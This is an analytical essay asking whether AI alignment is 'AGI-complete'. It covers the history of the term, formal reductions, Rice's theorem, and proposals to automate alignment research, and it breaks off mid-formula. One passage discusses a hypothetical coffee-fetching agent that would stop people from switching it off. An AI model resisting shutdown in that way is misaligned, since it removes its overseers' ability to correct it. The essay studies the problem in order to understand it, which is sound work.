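# Is AI Alignment an AGI-Complete Problem?

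## The claim and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Some writers hold that this problem is "AGI-complete", meaning that only artificial general intelligence (AGI) could solve it. An AGI is an AI that can do roughly all the cognitive tasks people can.

Nobody yet has a trusted method for aligning systems much more capable than people. One hope is to build an AI that is good at alignment research but too limited in other respects to do much harm, then have it work out how to align its more powerful successors. The claim matters to this plan because if alignment needs general intelligence, nobody can build such a limited AI. Any AI able to solve the problem would itself need aligning. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an essay on OpenAI's version of the plan,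 calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

Frontier developers still propose to solve alignment with automated research, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper also reports that some forecasters expect most of the work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. It disputes the plan on separate grounds, rejecting the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with model capabilities. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, treats such automation as an especially important use of AI labour and asks how it could fail.

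Even if alignment is AGI-complete, people may well be able to solve it given enough time, because they have general intelligence. The claim rules out getting the solution from a machine that lacks general intelligence.

A narrow system is an AI that is capable in a limited set of tasks and lacks the rest of general intelligence. The usual example is a chess program. Many possible systems fall between a chess program and AGI, broad in some ways and weak in others. Today's language models are in this range, but people disagree about where.

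A reduction from problem A to problem B is a cheap procedure that turns any instance of A into instances of B, so that whoever can solve B can solve A. Multiplication reduces to squaring, for instance, because

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

Someone who can square, add, subtract and divide by four can therefore multiply any two numbers. For example, 7 × 5 is (12² − 2²) / 4, or 35. Squaring cannot be much easier than multiplying, since an easy way to square would also give an easy way to multiply. Similarly, to show that alignment is as hard as every other cognitive problem, one has to turn the other problems into alignment, not the other way around. The fact that an AGI could do alignment research does not show that alignment is this hard, because an AGI could also do easy tasks such as long division.

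### Where "AI-complete" came from

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes a very long time. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. Many scheduling and route-planning problems are NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all of them.

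The earliest written uses of "AI-complete" appear in work on other subjects. Erik Mueller, in a 1987 doctoral thesis on programs that daydream, called daydreaming "but one more AI-complete problem", reasoning that whoever solved one problem in AI could solve all the others. In *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, Mallery (1988) credited the term to Montalvo in a footnote and explained that it meant a problem as difficult as "making computers as intelligent as people". Mallery's example was understanding natural language, which he needed for computer analysis of political texts.

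The term "AI-complete" entered the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, in March 1991. The entry defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution "presupposes" a human-level artificial intelligence, or "in other words, just too hard". Its examples are vision (a system that sees as well as a human) and natural language (a system that understands and speaks as well as one). Both "may appear to be modular", but every attempt up to 1991 had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to need. A later edition has the same wording, with the year changed to 2003.

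These uses do not quite agree. Mueller had a reduction in mind, where solving one problem also solves the rest. The glossary describes a dependence, where solving the problem first requires human-level intelligence. Mathematicians can prove reductions between NP-complete problems instead of relying on intuition, but nobody had written down any reductions for AI. Stuart Shapiro's 1992 encyclopedia entry listed natural language understanding as AI-complete because it requires encyclopedic knowledge, and he concluded that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. His argument rests on the breadth of knowledge the task requires, and it includes no procedure for turning, say, a vision problem into a language problem.

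In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy tried to supply the missing mathematical definitions, using an imagined subroutine that returns whatever answer human minds could give. He also summarised a 2010 classification in which Demasi and colleagues called problems that require human-level intelligence "AGI-bound" and anything at least as hard "AGI-hard". In *AI-Complete*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum (a site for alignment researchers), Alex_Altair and Costanza R define a problem as AI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating AGI, but add that people mostly use the term loosely, to convey a qualitative sense of how hard a problem is.

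The label's record is mixed. Machine translation was a standard example, yet translation programs became useful to millions of people while being able to do almost nothing else. A defender can reply that these programs were not as good as a human translator, and that large language models, which are far more general than anything in 1991, later closed most of the gap. This reply has some merit, but the people who applied the label were judging from failed attempts, which are weak evidence about what a task requires.

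### How the label reached alignment

Søren Elverlin's *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, which began as a talk to an AI safety reading group, is a clear example of applying the term to alignment. Elverlin assessed OpenAI's published plan against a management checklist (goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and concluded that it fell short on all five criteria. Under "achievable", he argued against the idea that a relatively narrow AI could contribute to alignment research while being too narrow to be dangerous. He wrote that people had called much easier problems AGI-complete and that research is widely thought to need general reasoning.

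When a reader asked Elverlin which easier problems he meant, he listed full self-driving, optical detection of objects, robust self-replicating machines and robots that collaborate with humans. He added that he had not seen a rigorous treatment of the concept. The list does little to support his argument, because small special-purpose programs now routinely detect objects in images. At least one of the easier problems therefore did not need AGI, even if people had called it AGI-complete. This does not affect his other reason, that research takes general reasoning, but that reason needs its own support.

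He was attacking the plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. Leike, who then led the company's alignment work, and his co-authors proposed building an AI only good enough to do alignment research as well as people do. They wrote that "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains would be enough for this, and that such systems should be easier to align than general-purpose ones.

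The quotation marks around "narrower" are in the original. A system can be narrower than AGI and still be very broad. By the following summer, the stated goal was more ambitious. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes a plan to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to finish the remaining alignment work within four years. This plan is closer to Elverlin's view of what the work requires, but does not fully match it, because an AI researcher can be human-level at research and poor at many other things.

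### Four claims in one phrase

People who call alignment AGI-complete may mean any of the following, and often seem to mean several at once.

1. The reduction claim: every cognitive problem reduces to alignment, so whoever could solve alignment could solve anything that people can.
2. The breadth claim: alignment draws on every major cognitive ability.
3. The exclusion claim: no narrow system could do the research.
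4. The danger claim: any system able to do the research would be dangerous.

The reduction claim is very strong, and it is the only one that matches the analogy with NP-completeness. If it holds, the exclusion claim follows for any single system that solves alignment, because an efficient conversion would let that system handle every other cognitive problem too, so it would not be narrow.

The breadth of a problem implies much less. A decathlon champion can run, jump and throw but would lose the hundred metres to a specialist, so success in a broad task does not mean success in each part. Breadth also does not show that one mind has to do everything. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* supports the breadth claim by observing that alignment can require deep knowledge of philosophy, mathematics, machine learning and economics, but universities cover all four by hiring different people.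 It is an open question whether alignment can be divided in the same way or whether one mind must have all the knowledge, and calling the problem "complete" tends to obscure that question.

Someone could accept the exclusion claim without believing in any reduction, for example because they think general intelligence has a threshold. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* compares such a threshold to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any computation that any computer can run. A set of rules either has this ability or lacks it, and a system that falls just short is qualitatively weaker than one that has it. If general intelligence works the same way, "nearly general" research assistants may be of little use. The analogy makes such a threshold easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that minds have one. Turing-completeness also concerns what a machine could compute with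 unlimited time and memory, whereas the plan to automate alignment depends on what a system can get done in months.

The danger claim concerns more than ability. A program that was good only at breaking into computers would be dangerous, while an AGI that its developers had somehow already aligned, or had contained well, might be fairly safe. When pressed to explain his position, Elverlin said he doubted that alignment research would turn out to be strictly easier than every dangerous task. Leike and his co-authors had admitted the same possibility in their list of limitations, writing that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

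The danger claim matters most for the practical question. If it is true, no safely limited AI can do the work, regardless of whether any problem reduces to another. If it is false, the plan might still be viable even if alignment needs AGI. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* supposes that alignment is AGI-complete and argues that a human-level system with the single task of speeding up alignment research would probably still be easier to align than one told to maximise human happiness, because the task is simpler to specify and its outputs are easier to judge.

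The following sections test the four claims, starting with the reduction claim. They then test the breadth claim by examining three abilities that people say make alignment general: inventing concepts, modelling minds and reasoning about adversaries. Next, they test the exclusion claim against proposals for dividing the work and the record of AI systems that have tried it, before turning to the danger claim.

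### Solving alignment and contributing to it

Elverlin objected to an AI that would "contribute to alignment research". The label "AGI-complete" applies to solving alignment, which is much harder. Solving alignment means having a method for aligning systems more capable than people, and good reason to trust it. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* sets a similar standard. It requires more than safe access to some minimal capability that might help with the rest of the problem, but it does not require confidence that the solution will hold for AIs as intelligent as physics allows.

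How high the bar is also depends on what "alignment" covers, which commenters argued about at length under Elverlin's post. Elverlin had written that the goal is for AI not to kill everyone. One commenter preferred to define the field as building systems that are "trying to do what their operators want them to do", and criticised a wider usage, attributed to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that covers all the research needed for advanced AI to produce good outcomes in the real world. Almost anything might count as alignment under the wider definition, so the claim that alignment needs general intelligence is nearly true by definition and so not very informative. The definition at the start of this section is closer to the commenter's. Like OpenAI's plan, it leaves out the question of whose intentions an AI should serve.

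Contributing to alignment research is easier. Leike and his co-authors reported in 2022 that a model trained to criticise its own summaries helped people find 50% more flaws in them on average. Nobody would have called that model an AGI, so if the exclusion claim means that no narrow system can contribute at all, it was already false then. But OpenAI's stated aim was to off-load "almost all of the cognitive labor" of alignment research, which is far more than providing useful criticism.

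*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that relates the share of a job a machine takes over to the speed of the whole job. If the machine does a fraction p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the job goes 1/(1 − p) times faster. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. Leike had spoken of automated researchers doing thousands of years of work every week. Even one thousand years per week is a speedup of 52,000, which requires automating about 99.998% of the work. In a more modest case, an AI writes papers that would each have taken a person 100 hours, and a person still spends an hour checking each one. The work then goes about 100 times faster, and its speed is limited by the time spent checking.

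The formula applies only if people can do the remaining work, however slowly, and that may not be true of alignment. If neither human researchers nor their narrow AI assistants can solve the last tenth of the problem, automating the other nine tenths only gets them to that part sooner.

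## Whether general intelligence formally reduces to alignment

The reduction claim holds that whoever could solve alignment could solve every cognitive problem, so it must specify which problems count. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that an unrestricted class of tasks includes questions that no computer program can answer, so nothing could be general in that sense. If someone restricts the class, "general" only means "good at the tasks in this class", and whether a system counts as general depends on which tasks were chosen. The computer scientists who tried to make AI-completeness precise chose the problems that people can solve.

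### A computer that can ask a person

In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) proposed a model of computation that includes a human. Complexity theory normally measures a problem by how many small mechanical steps a Turing machine, an idealised computer, needs to solve it. Shahaf and Amir's human-assisted Turing machine can also put questions to a person, whom the model treats as an oracle, a box that returns answers without showing how it got them. According to the University of Illinois' *Hard Problems for Artificial Intelligence, Easy Problems for Humans*, Amir wanted a theory of how problems that people solve easily but computers of the time struggled with relate to one another. One example is recognising that a picture of a chair hanging in mid-sky makes no sense.

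In *Toward Theoretical Techniques for Measuring the Use of Human Effort*, Crouser, Franklin and colleagues (2017) write the work needed to solve a problem in this model as a pair of numbers ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩, where Φ_H counts the questions put to the human and Φ_M counts the machine's steps. A problem's difficulty is the least work needed by any correct method. There may be no single lowest pair, because one method may need fewer questions and another fewer steps.

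*Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems* (Crouser, Ottley and Chang, 2013) gives an example credited to Shahaf and Amir. A computer has n items, each with a number, and must label each item 1 if its number is above a hidden threshold and 0 otherwise. A person can label any item correctly, but slowly. Asking the person about every item takes n questions. The computer can instead sort the items by number and ask about the middle one, which settles half the list, then repeat this on the remaining half. This takes about log₂ n questions, or ten for a thousand items.

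The same calculation applies to a conversation of n sentences. If the person remembers the conversation, the machine only has to pass on each new sentence. If the person forgets everything between questions, the machine has to resend the whole conversation each time, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + n sentences, so its work grows with the square of n.

Theorists still use human oracles, for example in research on AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AIs in which two of them argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as an oracle that takes a question and returns 0 or 1, and looks for rules of debate that solve many kinds of problem with few calls to it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the oracle random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. The oracle in these papers stands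 for a supervisor whose time is scarce, whereas Yampolskiy used it to define which problems count as AI problems.

### Yampolskiy's definitions and proofs

Yampolskiy's oracle is a function that maps text to text. One version, HumanBest, can compute anything that any person could. Another, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds. A computer may help the people inside the function with formats, for example by playing a video file, but not with the thinking, because then the function would also measure what computers can do.

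With this oracle he defined three classes:

- A problem is **AI-complete** if the human oracle can solve it and every other problem that the oracle can solve converts into it in polynomial time (roughly, without the conversion becoming unmanageable as problems get longer).
- A problem is **AI-hard** if some AI-complete problem reduces to it. People need not be able to solve it.
- A problem is **AI-easy** if a computer could solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem. The name misleads, since every AI problem is AI-easy, including the hardest.

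His first candidate for AI-completeness was the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is human. The proof first shows that the human oracle can solve the test, because the test requires human-like performance, which the oracle provides by definition. It then shows that any problem the oracle can solve can be converted into a Turing test with almost no work. The problem and its solution are both texts, so the judge can ask the problem as a question and expect the solution as the reply. Every AI problem therefore reduces to the Turing test.

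The second step has a weak point, because a machine could pass for human by saying it can't prove a difficult theorem, as most people would. The proof therefore needs a test that requires the best answer any person could give. Such a test is complete because the judge may ask anything. That is a good reason, but it means that the generality comes from the questions.

Once one problem is known to be complete, reducing it to another problem shows that the other is complete too. Yampolskiy reduced the Turing test to question answering by turning each of the judge's remarks into a question, including earlier remarks where needed. He then reduced question answering to speech understanding by running the questions through text-to-speech software.

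Chess fails, in his account, because a starting position on a standard board can hold only limited information. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁴. Picking out one of them takes about 146 bits, so a position can encode only about 18 typed characters, too few for most questions a judge might ask.

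Complexity theorists have proved that chess on boards of any size is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. In principle, a perfect player on all such boards could answer any yes-or-no question that a program could settle within that memory. But somebody would first have to write the program and convert it into a chess position. Nobody knows how to write a program that settles what a poem means, so the reduction is no help with that question.

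Yampolskiy defines programming as taking a description in plain language and producing code that meets all its requirements, stated or implied. The Turing test reduces to it easily, because for each remark by the judge, one can ask for a program that replies as an average person would and then run it. Programming is therefore AI-hard. Yampolskiy did not call it AI-complete, because some assignments may be beyond people. His example in 2012 was "Write a program to pass Turing Test", which is a weaker example now that people have built language models that do well in short versions of the test. Whether a problem is AI-complete can evidently change as people learn to do more.

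### What a proof about alignment would need

Alignment is AI-complete only if every problem that people can solve, such as translating a poem or diagnosing a rash, reduces to it. This means someone could rephrase the problem as an alignment problem with little effort, give it to an alignment solver, and read the translation or diagnosis off the result. A list of the abilities that alignment draws on may support the breadth claim, but it doesn't show that such a reduction exists.

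The opposite reduction, from alignment to general intelligence, is easy. If people can solve alignment, a judge could ask for the solution during a Turing test, so by Yampolskiy's argument alignment reduces to the Turing test. Dividing alignment into subtasks for weaker solvers is also a reduction from alignment. If it worked, it would be evidence against the exclusion claim.

Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* explains why a solver may use an ability that nobody else can access. A machine that translated difficult mathematics books perfectly might in some sense understand the mathematics, but nobody could ask it a question or get it to prove a theorem, because it would only translate. The essay concludes that no narrowly scoped problem can be AI-complete, because "interface matters".

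An alignment solver also has an interface. It might take an AI system and return a modified one, or take no input and return a training method. These details determine whether anyone could use it to translate a poem, and people who call alignment AGI-complete rarely specify them.

### Solving alignment once

A more basic obstacle is that completeness is a property of problems with infinitely many instances. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is hard in the NP-complete sense because the problem covers every possible set of towns. A single map has a fixed answer, so a program that just prints that answer solves that case immediately.

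Suppose solving alignment means finding one method that works for the AI systems people will actually build. The method is a finite text, so a program that prints the text would formally count as a solver, even though it has no intelligence. Finding the text may be extremely difficult, but completeness does not measure that kind of difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove, yet nobody calls it NP-complete, because it is a single statement rather than a class of problems.

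A defender can answer that developers will have to solve alignment repeatedly. Each new model is a new system to align, perhaps with new intentions, and a method that worked for one may fail for the next. This is a fair reply, and it turns alignment into a family of instances to which the definitions can apply, but the defender now has to say what an instance is and what the solver may do with it.

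### A worked example

Nobody appears to have published a reduction from general problem-solving to alignment, so the following example is original analysis. Suppose an instance of the alignment problem consists of a system and an intention, and the solver must return a system that fulfils the intention. Whether general problem-solving reduces to this problem depends on whether the solver may add abilities that the original system lacked.

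Suppose an alignment solver may write any program that meets the given intention, and call such a solver a builder. Any programming assignment can then be turned into an alignment problem. If the assignment is to sort a list of names, the system is an empty program, the intention is "sort any list of names", and the builder has to return a program that does so. Yampolskiy's programming problem therefore reduces to alignment, and since the Turing test reduces to programming, alignment is AI-hard for builders. This result is correct but trivial, because a builder is defined as a programmer who can write anything, so the reduction reveals nothing about alignment.

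Now suppose that the solver may only redirect abilities that the system already has. This redirector returns a system that pursues the intention as well as the original system's abilities allow. The reduction then fails when the input systems are weak. If someone gives the redirector the empty program and the intention "diagnose this rash", it has nothing to redirect, so the system it returns can't make a diagnosis. If someone gives it a chess engine, it might make the engine lose on purpose, but it could not make the engine diagnose the rash.

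The reduction also works if the input is a powerful AI that could diagnose the rash but is pursuing something else. The redirector points the AI at the rash, and the AI diagnoses it. However, whoever runs this reduction must already have the powerful AI, which supplies the medical knowledge. The redirector and the AI together are general, but that is little evidence that the redirector is general on its own.

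The difference between adding and redirecting shows up in a tiny program that can print only "yes" or "no" and is meant to print the true answer to a hard question. A solver that sets it to print the right word has supplied the answer itself, so it counts as a builder. A redirector would only have to make the program try its best, and this program can do no better than guess. *Fulfilling* an intention is different from *pursuing* it, since an honest but ignorant assistant can pursue its user's intention and fail to fulfil it. Most definitions of alignment, including the one used so far, are about pursuit.

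One reduction does hold, even for weak systems. If a simulated robot can fetch either a cricket bat or the animal, and the redirector is given the intention "bring me the bat, I'm late for cricket", the redirector has to work out which bat the speaker meant, and the robot's behaviour reveals the answer. Working out what people mean therefore reduces to alignment, provided that the solver has to accept intentions in ordinary language. If understanding language is itself AI-complete, as Shapiro thought, then general intelligence reduces to alignment too. Otherwise, the example shows only that alignment includes one broad ability. The failure of the medical example doesn't prove that no cleverer reduction exists, but it does put the burden of proof on those who say that one does.

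### Whether people can solve it

AI-completeness also requires that human minds can solve the problem, and nobody knows whether they can solve alignment. If they cannot, alignment might still be AI-hard, but it could not be AI-complete. Yampolskiy classified programming this way. The builder's version of alignment is almost certainly AI-hard but not AI-complete, since an intention might be "cure every cancer" and the builder would have to return a system that does it.

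Whether alignment is AI-complete or AI-hard matters for the plan to automate alignment research. If alignment were AI-complete, a human-level AI could solve it, given enough time. If it were AI-hard and too difficult for people to solve, a human-level AI would fail too, and developers would have to rely on a superhuman AI to explain how to align superhuman AIs.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* gives a reason for pessimism by arguing from theorems of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. Even if this is right, unpredictable behaviour can stay within limits. Someone watching a strong chess program can't predict its next move but can be sure it will be legal, because the programmers built in the rules.

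A smaller problem with the definition is that Yampolskiy's oracle allows computers to help only with formats, while alignment researchers use computers for nearly everything, including training the systems they study. People with computers may be able to solve alignment even if the strict human oracle cannot.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers argue that alignment is impossible to verify, and they usually rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties of programs, which depend on what a program does (such as whether it always stops) and not on how its code is written (such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines). It states that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

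The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it is aligned. Take some program M and write a new one that first runs M, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like an AI known to be aligned. If M stops, the new program is aligned. If M runs forever, the new program never does anything useful, which we assume counts as not aligned. Running the checker on the new program would therefore show whether M stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every M, so the checker cannot exist.

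This reduction runs in the right direction, from a known hard problem to checking alignment. But it doesn't support the AGI-complete claim, because its conclusion that no program can do this checking also applies to every AGI. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that intelligent machines are physical devices and so almost certainly cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. A task that is impossible for every machine gives no reason to prefer a general machine to a narrow one. Fox also concludes that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine's traits, such as being moral or contained, are decidable.

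The theorem is about *arbitrary* programs, but developers can design one that they are able to check. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can decide alignment for every possible AI, but note that people can build an unlimited number of provably aligned ones by combining parts and operations already proved safe. They argue that alignment should come from the architecture instead of from testing afterwards.

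An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes one such design. A judge function checks each output before the AI releases it, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output passes the judge's check, as long as the AI always finishes its computation. An AI agent, which runs a model in a loop, might never finish, so the designers add a counter that forces it to stop. The filter takes far less computation than exhaustive testing, because even a 100-character message, at eight bits per character, has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values.

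Writing the judge is the obvious difficulty, as the paper acknowledges. A judge that checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1 is easy to write, but one that recognises every harmful plan might need a great deal of intelligence, possibly as much as the AI it is judging. So the design gets around Rice's theorem without showing that a narrow system could do the judging.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system is not enough to guarantee an AGI's safety, because an AGI may keep modifying itself. No algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite systems, and checking even one of them may take impossibly long. This is a serious problem if a developer permits unrestricted self-modification, but a developer can also forbid it or allow only changes proven safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts such measures as sacrifices of generality.

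The same paper comes closest to stating AGI-completeness as a theorem. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any supervisor able to audit an AGI fully must itself be an AGI, because a weaker supervisor can inspect only part of the AGI's behaviour. But "AGI" here means a Turing-complete system capable of open-ended self-modification. A program that rewrites its own code at random could meet that definition without being able to hold a conversation. The paper's theorems also imply that even an AGI supervisor could not complete the full audit, so they do not identify a task that an AGI could do but a narrow system could not.

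### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a related result in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing. Under their strict definitions, no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a task, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

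For an AI, A, that judges whether programs always stop, the proof constructs a tailored program G. G takes as input a program P and a record of A's reasoning about P. If the record is genuine and ends with A's verdict that P always stops, G runs P on that same input and then returns something different from P's output. Otherwise, G stops immediately.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it only runs programs that A has correctly certified. If A certified G itself, someone could feed G its own code along with the record of that verdict, and G would have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. So A can never certify G. But anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this argument to conclude that G always stops, and so solve a task that A cannot.

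Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checking whether a program ever enters states defined in advance as harmful, which is closer to alignment. They also show that even if the AI may answer with probabilities that only have to be within 0.25 of the truth, it must still abstain on some program that stops with probability at least 0.99.

This result matters rather little for the AGI-complete claim. Solving alignment includes having good reason to trust the solution, but the result would rule out an accurate and trusted AI solving it only if alignment needed human-level reasoning in a very strict sense, where a single missed case is a failure. The missed cases are self-referential programs built around the particular AI, and Panigrahy and Sharan note that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. Perhaps the case to worry about is an AI that has to certify a successor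 that contains or consults that same AI. It could abstain there and leave the decision to people, which would be inconvenient but would not show that alignment needs an AGI.

### How earlier AI-complete problems fell

Without a proof, calling alignment "AGI-complete" is a prediction that only a general system will solve it. Yampolskiy describes a 2003 definition by Luis von Ahn and colleagues under which an AI problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that finding one would be hard. This definition depends on the state of the field, so a problem stops counting as hard once a program solves it. Fox recalls earlier predictions by prominent computer scientists that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go, but specialised programs eventually did both.

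Yampolskiy listed machine translation as a strong candidate in 2012, but it was automated in stages. *Generalized Task Markets for Human and Machine Computation* (Shahaf and Horvitz, 2010) had already described Lingua Mechanica, a project that planned which parts of a translation to give to people and which to machines. Narrow neural networks trained on translated texts then took over most everyday translation.

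Literary translation stayed difficult for machines for longer, and its largest improvement came from large language models. Cognitive Medium observes that a good translation of a novel may need to track allusions and wordplay over long stretches and reflect what the author expected readers to think. So the label fit everyday translation poorly and the hardest kind somewhat better.

Programming is a better case for the label. According to Yampolskiy, no program in 2012 could do it outside strictly restricted domains, despite decades of attempts to automate it. Language models trained on an enormous range of text as well as code now routinely write working software from plain descriptions. Most models that developers tune for coding start from the same broad training.

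If a task is AGI-complete, no specialised system should be able to do it, so a specialised system that succeeds refutes the label. A general system's success is only consistent with the label, because general systems can also do easy tasks. That success is stronger evidence when specialised systems had already failed at the task for decades, as they had with programming. Self-driving, which was on Elverlin's list, is harder to classify because the systems combine specialised parts with increasingly general ones.

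Even programming only partly supports the label "AGI-complete." Models can now do the ordinary work of writing software, but nobody has solved Yampolskiy's version of the problem, which covers every possible assignment. People also disagree about whether these models are AGIs. If they are not, ordinary programming needed a broad system but not a fully general one, and the same might be true of alignment.

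## Whether alignment needs new concepts

The breadth claim is that alignment draws on every major cognitive ability. Of these, inventing concepts is perhaps the hardest to picture in a narrow system. The argument that alignment needs it goes roughly as follows. Researchers lack the concepts to describe the problem properly. Nobody can specify the missing concepts in advance, because a precise enough specification would already be the concept. The search for them is open-ended and could lead into any field, so only a general system could carry it out.

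*AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone, illustrates the first step with an imagined textbook from a hundred years in the future. The textbook contains all the simple ideas that work in practice. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people could probably use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

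Yudkowsky compares the situation to a change in how people build neural networks. Each artificial neuron passes its input through a fixed function, and for decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Training adjusts the early layers with a signal that travels backwards from the output. Leaving aside the network's weights, each sigmoid layer multiplies this signal by at most 1/4, so less than a millionth of it remains after ten layers. The function that replaced the sigmoid, ReLU, is max(x, 0), and it passes the signal back at full strength for positive inputs. He fears that alignment researchers are still using the equivalent of sigmoids and will have only one try.

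ReLU was slow to catch on, but it was easy to test, which weakens the comparison. Once people knew what kind of function they wanted, a program could search for others like it. In 2017 Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, at Google, ran an automated search over combinations of simple functions and found one, Swish, that often did slightly better than ReLU in deep networks. The search program was very narrow, although people had given it both the simple functions to combine and the way to score the results.

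The same list has a better example of a missing concept. Suppose designers reward an agent for fetching coffee. It can't fetch coffee while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If the designers add a reward for shutting down, the agent may try to get people to shut it down. MIRI tried to find a coherent formula for an agent that would do neither, and failed. Researchers can describe the behaviour they want, but they don't know what sort of goal would produce it.

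Even so, the writers who stress these gaps think ordinary science could fill them. Yudkowsky accepts that people could solve every difficulty on his list given a hundred years and unlimited retries. Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, calls alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, and is pessimistic mainly because almost nobody works on the parts that seem central to him.

The argument that open-ended problems require general intelligence is weaker than it looks. Nobody can tell in advance which field will supply an idea. Charles Darwin credited an essay on human population by Thomas Malthus with helping him arrive at natural selection, and a system that knew only biology would not have had that help. This is a reason for an inventor to read widely, but Darwin did not need every other human ability, and a widely read machine might still be unable to run a company or deceive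 anybody.

### Research that nobody can test

Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual alignment research" for alignment work that people can't check by experiment or formal proof. They can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and they don't find out later who was right. His typical examples from outside alignment are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. Within alignment, he includes developing approaches that nobody can yet test, working out how AI might go wrong, and writing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). He also includes the first proposals for AI debate, from 2018.

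An idea is conceptual, in his sense, if people have to judge it before they can test it. Some early ideas about deceptive AI were conceptual when people proposed them, but researchers have since found ways to study them in real models.

Developing a new concept is not always conceptual research in this sense. Carlsmith does not count relativity, which changed what physicists meant by space and time, because astronomers could check its predictions. A safety case may count even if it contains no new ideas, because nobody can release a superintelligence many times to see how often things go well. Alignment might therefore need new concepts that people can test, untestable judgements that use old concepts, or both. An AI that is good at developing testable concepts might be poor at making untestable judgements.

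Carlsmith assumes that getting all the way to safe superintelligence will require conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can reach a nearer goal, an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, without major untestable advances. This is partly why he would automate the testable work first. If he is wrong and people need a lot of AI help with the untestable advances, the plan becomes circular unless a less capable AI can provide that help.

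He also asks how much untestable research went into learning to build rockets and nuclear reactors. He implies that the answer is not much, which seems right. However, rocket engineers could try again after their early rockets exploded, while Yudkowsky's main worry is that the first serious failure with a dangerous AI would leave no chance to try again.

### Insight or labour

Alignment may be hard because it needs a huge amount of work, much of which does not take exceptional insight. In a forum exchange on this question, however, one alignment researcher guessed that meaningful progress on alignment takes significantly more brainpower than meaningful progress towards AGI. The researcher's main reason was that it is easier to see that a system has got better at its tasks than to see that it will keep the same goal as it gets smarter. The researcher felt too dumb to get started, and said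 that smarter colleagues were failing too.

Another participant shared the guess but thought it was only weak evidence about how hard alignment is for society as a whole. The work of Newton, Maxwell and Shannon probably required more intelligence than helping to invent decent steam engines or rockets, but the engines and rockets took more hours of work, and probably more frustration and personal risk. The first researcher agreed, and guessed that alignment is both kinds of problem.

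A commenter replying to Yudkowsky went further and expected many alignment problems rather than one, resembling the ordinary engineering problems of building cars and skyscrapers. People usually ask how much it costs to build a car, rather than how hard it is in some absolute sense.

The two models make different predictions about cheap AI labour. Let p be the chance that a single attempt produces the missing idea. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

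1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

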